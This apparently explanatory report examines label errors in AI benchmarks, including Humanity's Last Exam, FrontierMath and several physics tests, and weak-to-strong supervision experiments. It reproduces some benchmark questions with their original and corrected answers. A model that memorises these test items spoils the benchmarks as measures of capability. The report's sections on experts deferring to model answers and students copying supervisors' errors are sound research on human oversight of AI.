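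FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials but not to ampules. On this reading, the correct answer is to use the ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects the mistake came from a slide on the California pharmacy regulator's website that can seem to apply the limit to both containers.

By FutureHouse's standard, this is an error because an authoritative text contradicts the answer key. It also counts towards the organisers' 25% if we treat the independent expert as a reviewer. Whether it would count towards their 18% depends on the discussion, in which other reviewers might read the chapter and reject the key, or find the slide and side with the writer. The two sides disagree about what a document requires, so reading it carefully should settle the matter better than counting reviewers.

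If FutureHouse is right, this is a label error in the strict sense, and a stronger model might detect it. The question could enter HLE only if none of the models in the automatic check answered "one hour", and "immediately" is an obvious alternative. But FutureHouse found that the slide often misleads AI research tools into repeating the answer in the key. A model that searches the web could therefore do worse on this question than one that recalls the standard.

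The definitions differ more clearly on a question about what adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, have been seen eating. The options include fungus, several foods with New Zealand names, such as māhoe pollen, and nectar, which is the keyed answer. FutureHouse found no record of a snakefly feeding on nectar, and a study of related insects' stomachs had found aphids and some pollen but no nectar. The writer said that several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and that no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand, which rules out most of the other options.

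The organisers say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers who didn't know this looked for independent proof of the answer. By that standard, nectar is an acceptable answer because eliminating the other options leaves little else. A strong model could eliminate the same options and also choose nectar, so it wouldn't detect the error even if snakeflies never drink nectar.

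### What HLE-Verified revised

The largest recheck so far is *HLE-Verified*, a project by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In it, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups. Their first version lists 641 questions as verified without changes, 1,170 as revised, and 689 as uncertain. A later count moves 27 questions from revised to verified, giving 668, 1,143 and 689. The calculations below use the first version because it has the detailed results.

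Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the writer's explanation separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed this evidence. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds for thinking it sound. If it seemed faulty but fixable, models and two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. They left a question in the uncertain group when they couldn't settle it, for example because the experts still disagreed or it required specialist knowledge they lacked.

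The revised questions, counted as either 1,170 or 1,143, include some whose answers were correct, so their 46–47% share of the exam is not the rate of wrong answers. Some had a fault only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others had a correct answer but badly worded or badly formatted text. Among questions that weren't accepted unchanged, the experts found more invalid explanations than valid ones, but judged about half of the answers fully valid.

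Model scores can be used to estimate how many questions had revisions that could affect marking. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and reported scores for the full set and for the questions whose text or answer had changed. If nothing else changed, dividing a model's gain on the full set by its gain on the changed questions gives their share of the set. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the full set and 29.94 on the changed questions, which gives a share of 26%. Four other models also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the text-only questions, or roughly 560, therefore had a new text, a new answer or both.

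Zhai and colleagues don't state how many answers were wrong, but their breakdown by subject allows a rough estimate. Among the questions not accepted unchanged, 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine were invalid. In computer science, 65% were valid, so at most 35% were invalid. In chemistry, 67% were valid, so at most 33% were invalid. These four subjects make up 69% of HLE, or about 1,725 questions.

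The share of those 1,725 that the experts declined to accept unchanged is unknown. Across all subjects, the share was 74%. It would be 63% in these four if the experts accepted nothing in the other subjects, where they had the most trouble verifying answers. These two rates imply about 300 to 470 invalid answers in the four subjects, equal to 12–19% of the whole benchmark. Most are plainly incorrect, but some are incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

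That range includes the organisers' 15.4%, although the two methods count different things. The same calculation puts invalid answers at 24–28% of biology and medicine questions, if the experts accepted those at a typical rate. This is closer to FutureHouse's 29% than to the organisers' 18%, but it isn't fully independent support because Zhai and colleagues knew of FutureHouse's results when they began.

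The true total is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out errors among the 689 uncertain questions. If a fifth of those had wrong answer keys, for example, the total would rise to 18–24% of the benchmark. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts couldn't determine whether most of the doubtful answers were right, though a separate 2026 audit rechecked HLE's physics questions.

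### How many of the wrong answers models had right

A capable model could easily detect some of the errors. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The probability of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the drafted piece. If the models are identical, the ratio is 1, so every piece is accepted.

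The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware can round the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, arguing that the writer had confused the algorithm with its implementation. A model that gave the textbook answer would not have matched the original key, so such a question could get past the automatic check.

A mathematics question had a wrong formula for the size of a space that geometers write as H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)). In elementary terms, the task is to choose n + 1 linear expressions f₀, …, fₙ in the variables x₀, …, xₙ so that

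x₀f₀ + x₁f₁ + … + xₙfₙ = 0

and to count the independent ways of doing so. Each expression has n + 1 coefficients, so there are (n + 1)² in all. The condition requires the coefficient of every product of two variables to vanish, and there are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 such products. Each gives one independent equation, which leaves

(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

This is the corrected answer in HLE-Verified. With two variables (n = 1), it gives a single solution up to scaling, f₀ = x₁ and f₁ = −x₀. The experts found the original error by working out small cases like this one, which a model could also do.

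The scores on the changed questions give a rough reading of d across many such cases:

| Model | Full set after revision | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 8% | 47% |
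| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 8% | 43% |

If every changed question had simply had a wrong key, the last column would equal d, which would range from 43% to 52%. The seven models' scores on the full set differ by up to 19 points, but their values of d would differ by at most 9. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest of the seven, would have answered 43% of the wrongly keyed questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro 49%.

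The way HLE's organisers selected questions may explain part of this. They kept questions that models got wrong according to the key, so a question with a correct key had to be hard, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Once the keys are corrected, weaker models should be able to answer those easy questions too. Grok's results fit this explanation, since its full-set score implies that it answered about 24% of the unchanged questions correctly, compared with 43% of the changed ones. But Gemini 3 Pro scored about 48% on the unchanged questions, almost the same as on the changed ones. Perhaps about half of the changed questions are easy for all seven models, and the rest are hard for all of them or still have wrong keys. Total scores can't show whether the models answered the same questions correctly.

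The gain on the full set is a more direct guide to the number of detectable errors. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points, depending on the model, which is the net share of text-only questions on which a model was scored wrong in the original version and right in the revised one. Multiplying the 26% of questions that were changed by a d of 43–52% gives a slightly higher figure, 11–14%, because that figure also counts questions on which the model had already matched the original key.

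Both figures probably overstate the detectable label errors, because some of the questions were changed. One chemistry question gave inconsistent numbers because its writer had used wrong molecular masses. Zhai and colleagues corrected the numbers so that three copies of a protein and three of a lipid together weigh 101,553 daltons. The lipid then weighs 1,501 daltons, which suggests cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes. A model that fails the original question and solves the corrected one hasn't caught a wrong label, because the original was ill-posed. By the rough count above, between half and three-quarters of the changed questions had invalid answers, and the rest had valid answers but faulty text.

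The models' role in the verification is harder to account for. Zhai and colleagues had models propose repairs after seeing the question, the original answer and earlier models' responses. Under separate prompts, a model chose between the candidate repairs and a model audited the result. Zhai and colleagues told the models to leave an answer blank if they were unsure, and experts made the final decisions. But the experts were choosing among answers that models had helped to supply, on questions hard enough to have fooled earlier reviewers. Experts in that position may defer to a model even when it is wrong, as Huang and colleagues' specialists sometimes did.

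If the experts wrongly adopted the models' shared answer on a tenth of the changed questions, the models would be wrongly credited on all of those questions, and up to 10 points of the 43–52% would be false. Such mistakes would also make the seven models look more alike than they are, since models often give the same wrong answer.

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revisions. We would expect this drop if the model had been confidently right and the old answer keys wrong, but also if the experts had adopted answers that models gave with confidence, so stated confidence doesn't settle the matter.

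## FrontierMath and six physics benchmarks rechecked in 2026

The teams that produced rival estimates for Humanity's Last Exam examined different questions and counted different things as errors. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, is a simpler case because Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, also published the main estimates of its error rate. Epoch AI's first estimate, in 2024, was about 5%, and by June 2026 its estimate had risen to 42%.

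FrontierMath grew to 350 original problems, almost all unpublished. Tiers 1–3 had 300 problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 had 50 at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answer is often a large whole number or a symbolic expression, and a short program checks it. Epoch AI aimed to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%.

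### From one problem in 20 to 42%

Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They compare this with ImageNet's error rate, which also rose when experts spent longer on each label.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) gave the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%. Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative.

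Seven months later, Epoch AI announced on its web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. After human review, it released a second version on 12 June 2026. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this version corrects 135 problems and drops another 12. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original 350.

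| Part of the test | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The research-level problems were no more likely to have errors than the easier ones, but Epoch AI removed a much larger share of them. About a third of the 350 problems, or 117, were flagged in May. Even if all those flags were right, about 30 more faulty problems were found over the next month.

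### Why the estimate rose

The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 42% of the test was faulty and the 2024 subsample contained only 20 problems, there was about a 1 in 3,500 chance that it would include one faulty problem or none.

The problems that Epoch AI added later can't explain the difference between a 5% error rate and 147 faulty problems either. A version from November 2024 had 180 problems. If 5% of those were faulty, about 81% of the 170 added later would have to be faulty to reach 147. The second reviewers must therefore have missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. If the early problems were as faulty as the later ones, the reviewers caught roughly one error in eight.

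A broader definition of an error may account for part of the rise. The 42% includes more than wrong answers, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The 2024 reviewers might have accepted some of them, such as a missing condition that any specialist would assume. But the 7% estimate already included fatally ambiguous statements and faults in the answer key or the checking program, so the written definition had not changed much.

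The other two explanations are that the 2026 auditors put more effort into each problem and that they were more capable. A reviewer who reads the writer's solution can miss a mistake that would be obvious to someone who solved the problem independently. But at eight hours each, solving all 350 problems again would take 2,800 hours of specialists' time. Publishing a problem did not ensure that its mistakes were found, either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a nonsensical formula in the first sample problem Epoch AI published, which apparently nobody had reported before. The problem's writer confirmed the mistake, and Epoch AI has since fixed it.

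Models could not have provided the missing effort in 2024, when the best of them solved less than 2% of the problems. If a model's answers differ from the benchmark's on 98% of problems, the differences don't help an auditor decide which answers to check. The best single run had reached 29% by October 2025, and in June 2026 the leading model solved 87% of the corrected problems in Tiers 1–3. Such a model can attempt every problem several times at little cost.

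More capable models therefore probably explain most of the rise, largely because they made it practical to check every problem thoroughly. But human specialists given 2,800 hours might have found most of the same errors.

### What the corrections say about detectable errors

Epoch AI's changelog doesn't divide the 147 faulty problems into wrong answers, faulty statements and faulty checking programs, but *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a few earlier repairs in more detail. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had mishandled one Tier 4 problem. When Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that five versions or settings of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. Epoch AI also corrected the faulty statement of another Tier 4 problem and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

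A public sample problem is harder to classify. Its statement contained a mistake but still had a definite answer, 281,718,171,540, which several models had been giving. The recorded answer was for the problem the writer had meant to set. It was wrong for the problem as written, so this was a detectable label error. A model could have matched the key only by guessing what the writer had intended.

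Lucky guesses are very unlikely on FrontierMath, so when a model matches a recorded answer, the match is good evidence that the answer is right. By October 2025, over about 130 runs, models had at least once matched the recorded answer to 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Unless models had memorised wrong answers or made the same mistakes as the problem writers, all the wrong recorded answers must have been among the other 125 problems (43%).

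This is the same percentage of Tiers 1–3 that Epoch AI later corrected or removed. The match is probably a coincidence, since some of the faulty problems must have had correct keys that models could match. But it means that a large share of the problems that looked unsolvable may have been faulty. In 2025, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. It would have failed whether a problem was too hard or its key was wrong.

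Every model's score rose on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. It missed about 37 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Of the 123 corrected problems in those tiers, at least 113 are private. Even if all of Fable 5's misses were on corrected problems, it solved at least two-thirds of the private corrected problems in their new form.

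That would be a lower limit on the detection share, d, if every correction had replaced a wrong key, but some may have changed the question instead, as in HLE-Verified. The estimate is also partly circular, because models helped find the errors. The review was more likely to catch an error if models could solve the problem, and less likely if they made the same mistake as the problem's writer.

### Sorting physics failures by cause

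*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, the Yale-led audit that includes the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), sorts cases by cause, which FrontierMath's changelog does not. Physicists examined cases from six tests and gave each a single cause: a model error, a grader error or a "benchmark error", which covers both label errors and ill-posed items. Benchmark errors take precedence, so a case with one counts as a benchmark error even if the model also made a mistake.

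| Test | Questions covered | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Benchmark errors as a share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 13% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 26% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 18% |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 38% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 60% |
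| Total | 608 | 194 | 95 | 19 | 32% |

Of the 308 attributed errors, 194 (63%) were benchmark errors, 95 (31%) were grader errors, and 19 (6%) were the model's. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based scoring. For example, PHYBench's program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the key's √6P/18.

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist mainly of exercises and exam questions, or problems of similar difficulty, and 19% of their questions had benchmark errors. Experts wrote new questions for the other three tests, and 44% of those had benchmark errors. Established exercises may be more reliable because generations of students have tried them. HLE's writers also had to produce questions on which several models were marked wrong, and this favours questions with wrong answer keys.

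### Which errors the physics audit could miss

For the first four tests in the table, the auditors checked only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE and PHYBench question, and one accepted answer excluded the question from the audit. It had one attempt at each PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics question.

This design misses any wrong key that the model matched and any ill-posed question it answered as the writer intended, so the benchmark error rates for these four tests are minimums. The design should still miss few detectable label errors, because a model that consistently gives the right answer will never match a wrong key. The main exceptions are questions on which the model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes the one in the key.

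CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions on the theory of solids and liquids, illustrates how many errors an audit can miss if it checks only the questions a model fails. Experts checked all 50 questions and found errors in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each original question four times, matching the recorded answer at least once on 36 questions and never on the other 14. At least 16 of the 30 faulty questions were therefore among the 36, so an audit of only the 14 failures would have missed more than half of the faulty questions. Many of those missed probably had an unstated assumption that the model could guess.

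Repeated attempts also make the model look more reliable. On HLE physics, 12 of the 98 questions it failed every time were sound. With one attempt, the list would also have included some questions that the model can usually solve. The model matched the key on 78.7% of attempts at the 116 questions that the auditors kept, so a single run would produce about 25 mismatches on them. If it also failed all 86 faulty questions, about 22% of its mismatches would be on kept questions, compared with 12% in the audit.

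### How far to trust the physicists' verdicts

Physics PhD students reviewed the failures on the first four tests. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and initially agreed on the cause for 71%, and a third review settled the rest. Of the 56 disagreements, 34 were over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, only one of the two students blamed the model, so the low number of model errors is more reliable than the split between benchmark and grader errors.

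The students also saw a preliminary AI-written review, which may have led both to the same mistake. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, one expert checked each question and could use AI tools, though the audit's protocol asked experts to outline their own approach before reading the recorded solution.

The rise in scores after the audit is weaker evidence that the dropped questions were faulty than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% when the auditors dropped the 86 faulty questions. If the model had matched none of the listed answers to those questions, dropping them would have raised its score to about 82%, even if the questions had been sound. The evidence that they were faulty is the reviewers' judgements, which a score calculated without those questions can't confirm.

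Correcting the grading had a clearer effect on PHYBench. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%. Afterwards, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead. Only 13 questions were dropped, so most of the change came from accepting correct answers written in a different form. The original ranking was misleading, unlike FrontierMath's, partly because it depended on how well each model's notation suited the scoring program.

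A separate audit supports the high error rate for CritPt, a collection of research-style physics challenges. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. If the experts reviewed all 70 challenges, they corrected 44%, close to the 38% error rate that the Yale-led team found in the 56 challenges it reviewed.

### Wrong keys and ill-posed questions in physics

At most 173 of the 194 benchmark errors found by the physics audit were wrong answer keys, and the true number, which the audit doesn't report, is probably much lower. The other 21 errors were in CritPt, whose official answers are secret, so the auditors could fault only its problem statements.

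One clear example comes from HLE. An observer sees four distant stars, S₁ to S₄, with the same apparent angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees S₁ and S₂ at a right angle and S₃ at 135° to both. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j for the second observer, the question asks for

(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄)

The recorded answer was −√2. This can't be right, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative.

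To find the correct value, one needs to know how motion changes the apparent angles. In special relativity, moving from one observer to another multiplies 1 − cos θᵢⱼ by one factor that depends only on star i and another that depends only on star j. Now consider the products

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) and (1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)

Each product contains every star once, so a change of observer multiplies both by the same amount. They are equal for the first observer, who sees the same angle everywhere, so they are also equal for the second. Rearranging gives

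(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃)

The angles on the right are 90° and 135°, which gives 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer, and the scorer rejected it. According to the reviewer, the question's writer had the correct algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong. This label error is detectable, and it is probably a random slip that a model in training could not learn to predict.

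PHYBench had a wrong key that is just as easy to reject. Two spacecraft travel at equal speeds relative to a moving medium, and an outside observer measures their speeds as v₁ and v₂. The question asks for the lowest possible speed of the medium. The key's formula always simplifies to zero, but if the medium were at rest, the observer would measure equal speeds, so the key is wrong whenever v₁ and v₂ differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's formula is zero only when they are equal.

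Other faulty questions have no answer that a stronger model could find. One PRISM-Physics question asks whether an electron takes 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds to reach a detector, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient, and the scorer marked it wrong because the answer key was 33. Although this isn't a label error, training on the question would reward a model for claiming to know something it couldn't have worked out.

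One CritPt challenge requires the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A model with good knowledge of the field might guess the writer's convention, but a wrong guess would not be a mistake in physics.

A UGPhysics question about a mass on a spring falls between the two categories. At one strength of friction, called critical damping, the mass returns to rest as quickly as possible without overshooting. The question is whether, for certain starting conditions, the mass can reach its resting position sooner with weaker friction. The key's answer is no, but the right answer is yes, because the mass can pass through that position early and swing beyond it. The reviewer thought the writer might have meant "without overshoot", in which case the key would be right and the question badly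 worded.

Without a count of wrong keys, we can only roughly estimate the detectable errors in HLE physics. If all 86 faulty questions had wrong keys and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each correctly, the detectable share, e × d, would be 43%. If wrong keys made up 22% of the faults, as in MMLU, about 19 questions (9%) would have them. The number could well be higher, because choosing questions that the model always fails favours wrong keys over ambiguous questions, where the model may guess the intended answer.

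CritPt may also have wrong answer keys, but outsiders can't check them directly because the official answers are secret. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm with access to the official scoring, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on all 70 challenges. Judged against the Yale-led team's own answers, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 original statements that the team reviewed. Even if it had failed all 14 other challenges, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the official figure.

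The auditors attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation. Faulty scoring, as on PHYBench, could explain it, but so could wrong official answers. The two evaluations may also have given the model different tools. Some of the auditors' answers may have been wrong in the same way as the model's, since the auditors could use AI tools to derive them.

### Auto Benchmark Audit's survey of 168 benchmarks

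Expert audits like these cover a few hundred questions at a time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Auto Benchmark Audit, that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions and long programming jobs. For each task, the model read the instructions, the recorded answer or tests, and any supporting files, then listed any problems it found, with evidence. It rated problems as major if they made the task unsolvable and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around them.

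The model reported a major problem in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems varied widely by field:

| Field | Tasks | Share with a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

These are rates of reported problems, and some of the reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues had people check 56 major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks. The checkers fully confirmed 73% of the findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. Because the sample is small, the 73% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the same rate held across all 168 benchmarks, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed major problem. This is only a rough adjustment, because the 12 benchmarks were not chosen at random and some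 tasks had several findings.

Auto Benchmark Audit also misses real problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, independently fixed 21 problems. The system had found 14 of them in full and three in part. In that trial, it could also read records of models attempting the tasks, which it couldn't do in the main survey. It audited eight benchmarks both with and without these records. When it read only the instructions and files, it identified only about half of the tasks in which the records revealed a major problem. False alarms raise the estimate and missed problems lower it, so the true rate could be above or below 25.7%.

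The results of another automated auditor, BenchGuard, depended heavily on the set-up. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that BenchGuard exactly matched 83.3% of the problems experts had identified in 50 bioinformatics tasks. When Wang and colleagues compared the two systems on the same tasks, each using only Claude Opus 4.6, BenchGuard matched 54.2% and their own system 62.5%. But BenchGuard's full audit of the 50 tasks cost less than $15, or about 30 cents per task, so it is practical to check every task and have people review only the flagged ones.

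Few of the major problems in mathematics and science were wrong answer keys. Unclear or incomplete instructions accounted for 65% of the major problems in mathematics and 69% in science. If all the remaining ones were wrong keys, each on a different task, the label error rate would be about 6% in mathematics and 11% in science. Those figures may be too high because they also include faulty grading. But the model could see the recorded answers, so it may have accepted some wrong ones.

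## How the detectable share changes as the capability gap widens

In the audits described so far, people supplied most of the labels, and auditors often had to argue about which answer was true. Experiments with model supervisors avoid much of this difficulty by using questions whose answers researchers already trust. A small model labels the questions, and researchers grade both its labels and a stronger model's answers against the trusted answers. They can then see how the detection share, d, changes as the capability gap between the two models widens.

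### The accuracy gap as a lower bound

Each question falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the strong model is right, only the supervisor is right, or both are wrong. If M is the strong model's accuracy and L is the supervisor's, then

M = (both right) + (only the strong model right)

L = (both right) + (only the supervisor right)

Subtracting L from M removes the questions that both get right, which leaves

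(only the strong model right) = (M − L) + (only the supervisor right)

The left-hand side is the detectable share, e × d. It equals the accuracy gap plus the share of questions on which the supervisor is right and the model is wrong. The second term can't be negative, so the detectable share is at least as large as the gap. The lower limits given earlier for GPQA come from this inequality.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, and compare two stronger models:

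| | Strong model at 80% | Strong model at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62% | 66% |
| Only the strong model right | 18% | 24% |
| Only the supervisor right | 8% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 6% |
| Accuracy gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Detection share (d) | 60% | 80% |

In both cases, the supervisor gets 30 of every 100 labels wrong. The 80% model has the right answer for 18 of those 30, so d is 60%, and the 90% model has it for 24, so d is 80%. Using the accuracy gap to count detectable errors would give only 10 and 20. This undercount shrinks as the strong model improves because there are fewer questions that only the supervisor gets right.

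Accuracies alone don't fix d, because the overlap between the two sets of errors also matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for this overlap. They apply it to false claims that two models both accept, but it holds for any two sets of errors. If m is the strong model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two sets, then

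(both wrong) = e × m + ρ × √[e(1 − e)] × √[m(1 − m)]

If the errors were uncorrelated, d would equal the strong model's accuracy, 80% or 90% here. The lower values in the table imply correlations of about 0.33 and 0.22. If the correlation had stayed at 0.33 as the model improved, the label and the model would both have been wrong on 7.5% of questions, and d would have been 75%.

The share of items that both the supervisor and the better model get wrong also can't exceed the better model's error rate. Even if the 90% model were wrong only where the supervisor was wrong too, d would be 67%. Smaller improvements don't guarantee that d rises. If a model went from 80% to 85% accuracy and all its remaining errors coincided with the supervisor's, d could fall from 60% to 50%.

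### Why disagreements become more informative

The share of disagreements that are label errors can rise much faster than d. Take a more accurate supervisor, with an error rate of 5%:

| d | f | Model's accuracy | Detectably wrong labels | Correct labels the model disputes | Label errors among the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 94.75% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 49% |
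| 95% | 1% | 98.8% | 4.75% | 0.95% | 83% |

From the first row to the second, the detectable share less than doubles, but the share of disagreements that are label errors rises nearly tenfold. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so most of the change comes from the fall in f. From the second row to the third, the number of detectable errors hardly changes, but each disagreement is far more likely to be a label error. An audit can therefore find many more errors with a better model even when the older model already had the right answer for most of the mislabeled items, which may be part of why FrontierMath's estimated error rate rose so sharply.

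The first two models in the table are less accurate than their supervisor, as were the models that Nahum and colleagues tested. For the second, the gap is −0.25 points. The supervisor is right and the model wrong on 4.75% of questions, so by the identity, 4.5% of labels are still detectably wrong.

### Small models labelling for large ones

The best-known experiment with model supervisors is an OpenAI study from 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people have to train models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people. They worked with models from the GPT-4 family and followed three steps:

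1. They trained a small model on a task using true labels, then had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to estimate how well it could have done.

The student was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the supervisor and the copy trained on true labels. If the supervisor scored 70%, the copy 90% and the student 80%, the student would have closed half the gap.

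Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the figure was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

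The students often agreed with the supervisor on noticeably more examples than it had labelled correctly, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. But larger students consistently copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although all of them had been trained on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The language tasks have only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. On those tasks, the detection share therefore rose with the student's size.

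Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with smaller open models and published enough detail to estimate d. They paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion and used 15 of the language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions and the strong models trained on true labels on 86.3%. Goel and colleagues put the ceiling for the two models' combined knowledge at 89.2%. If that is the share on which at least one was right, the identity gives:

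- only the strong model right: 89.2 − 79.2 = 10.0%
- only the supervisor right: 89.2 − 86.3 = 2.9%
- accuracy gap: 86.3 − 79.2 = 7.1 points

The supervisor's error rate was 20.8%, so the detectable share, d, was about 48%. That is far below the 86% expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes in the tasks' "true" labels, since a wrong answer key can make both models look wrong on the same question.

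The students trained on the supervisors' labels were right on 71.9% of the test questions where the supervisor was wrong and the strong model trained on true labels was right. They were wrong on the other three in ten, roughly, of these detectable errors. This is fairly direct evidence that wrong labels can teach a model to give false answers where it could have given true ones.

### Whether more training would remove the advantage

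Correct answers may survive because many of a supervisor's errors are hard to imitate. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student corrects its supervisor when it can't fit the mistakes without making additional ones. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) use a simplified mathematical student that can learn only certain patterns to show how much this depends on the kind of error. In their example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The student's error is lower when the supervisors' largest errors follow patterns that it can't represent.

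This fits the earlier distinction between systematic and random errors. It also raises a doubt about relying on greater capability, because a more capable student can represent more patterns, including its supervisor's misconceptions. Burns and colleagues' larger students still copied fewer errors, but they trained briefly and on limited data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the labels should eventually imitate the supervisor perfectly.

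Their experiments already showed signs of this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required true labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites similar results from large studies of models trained on other models' outputs, where adding more examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the capability gap was large.

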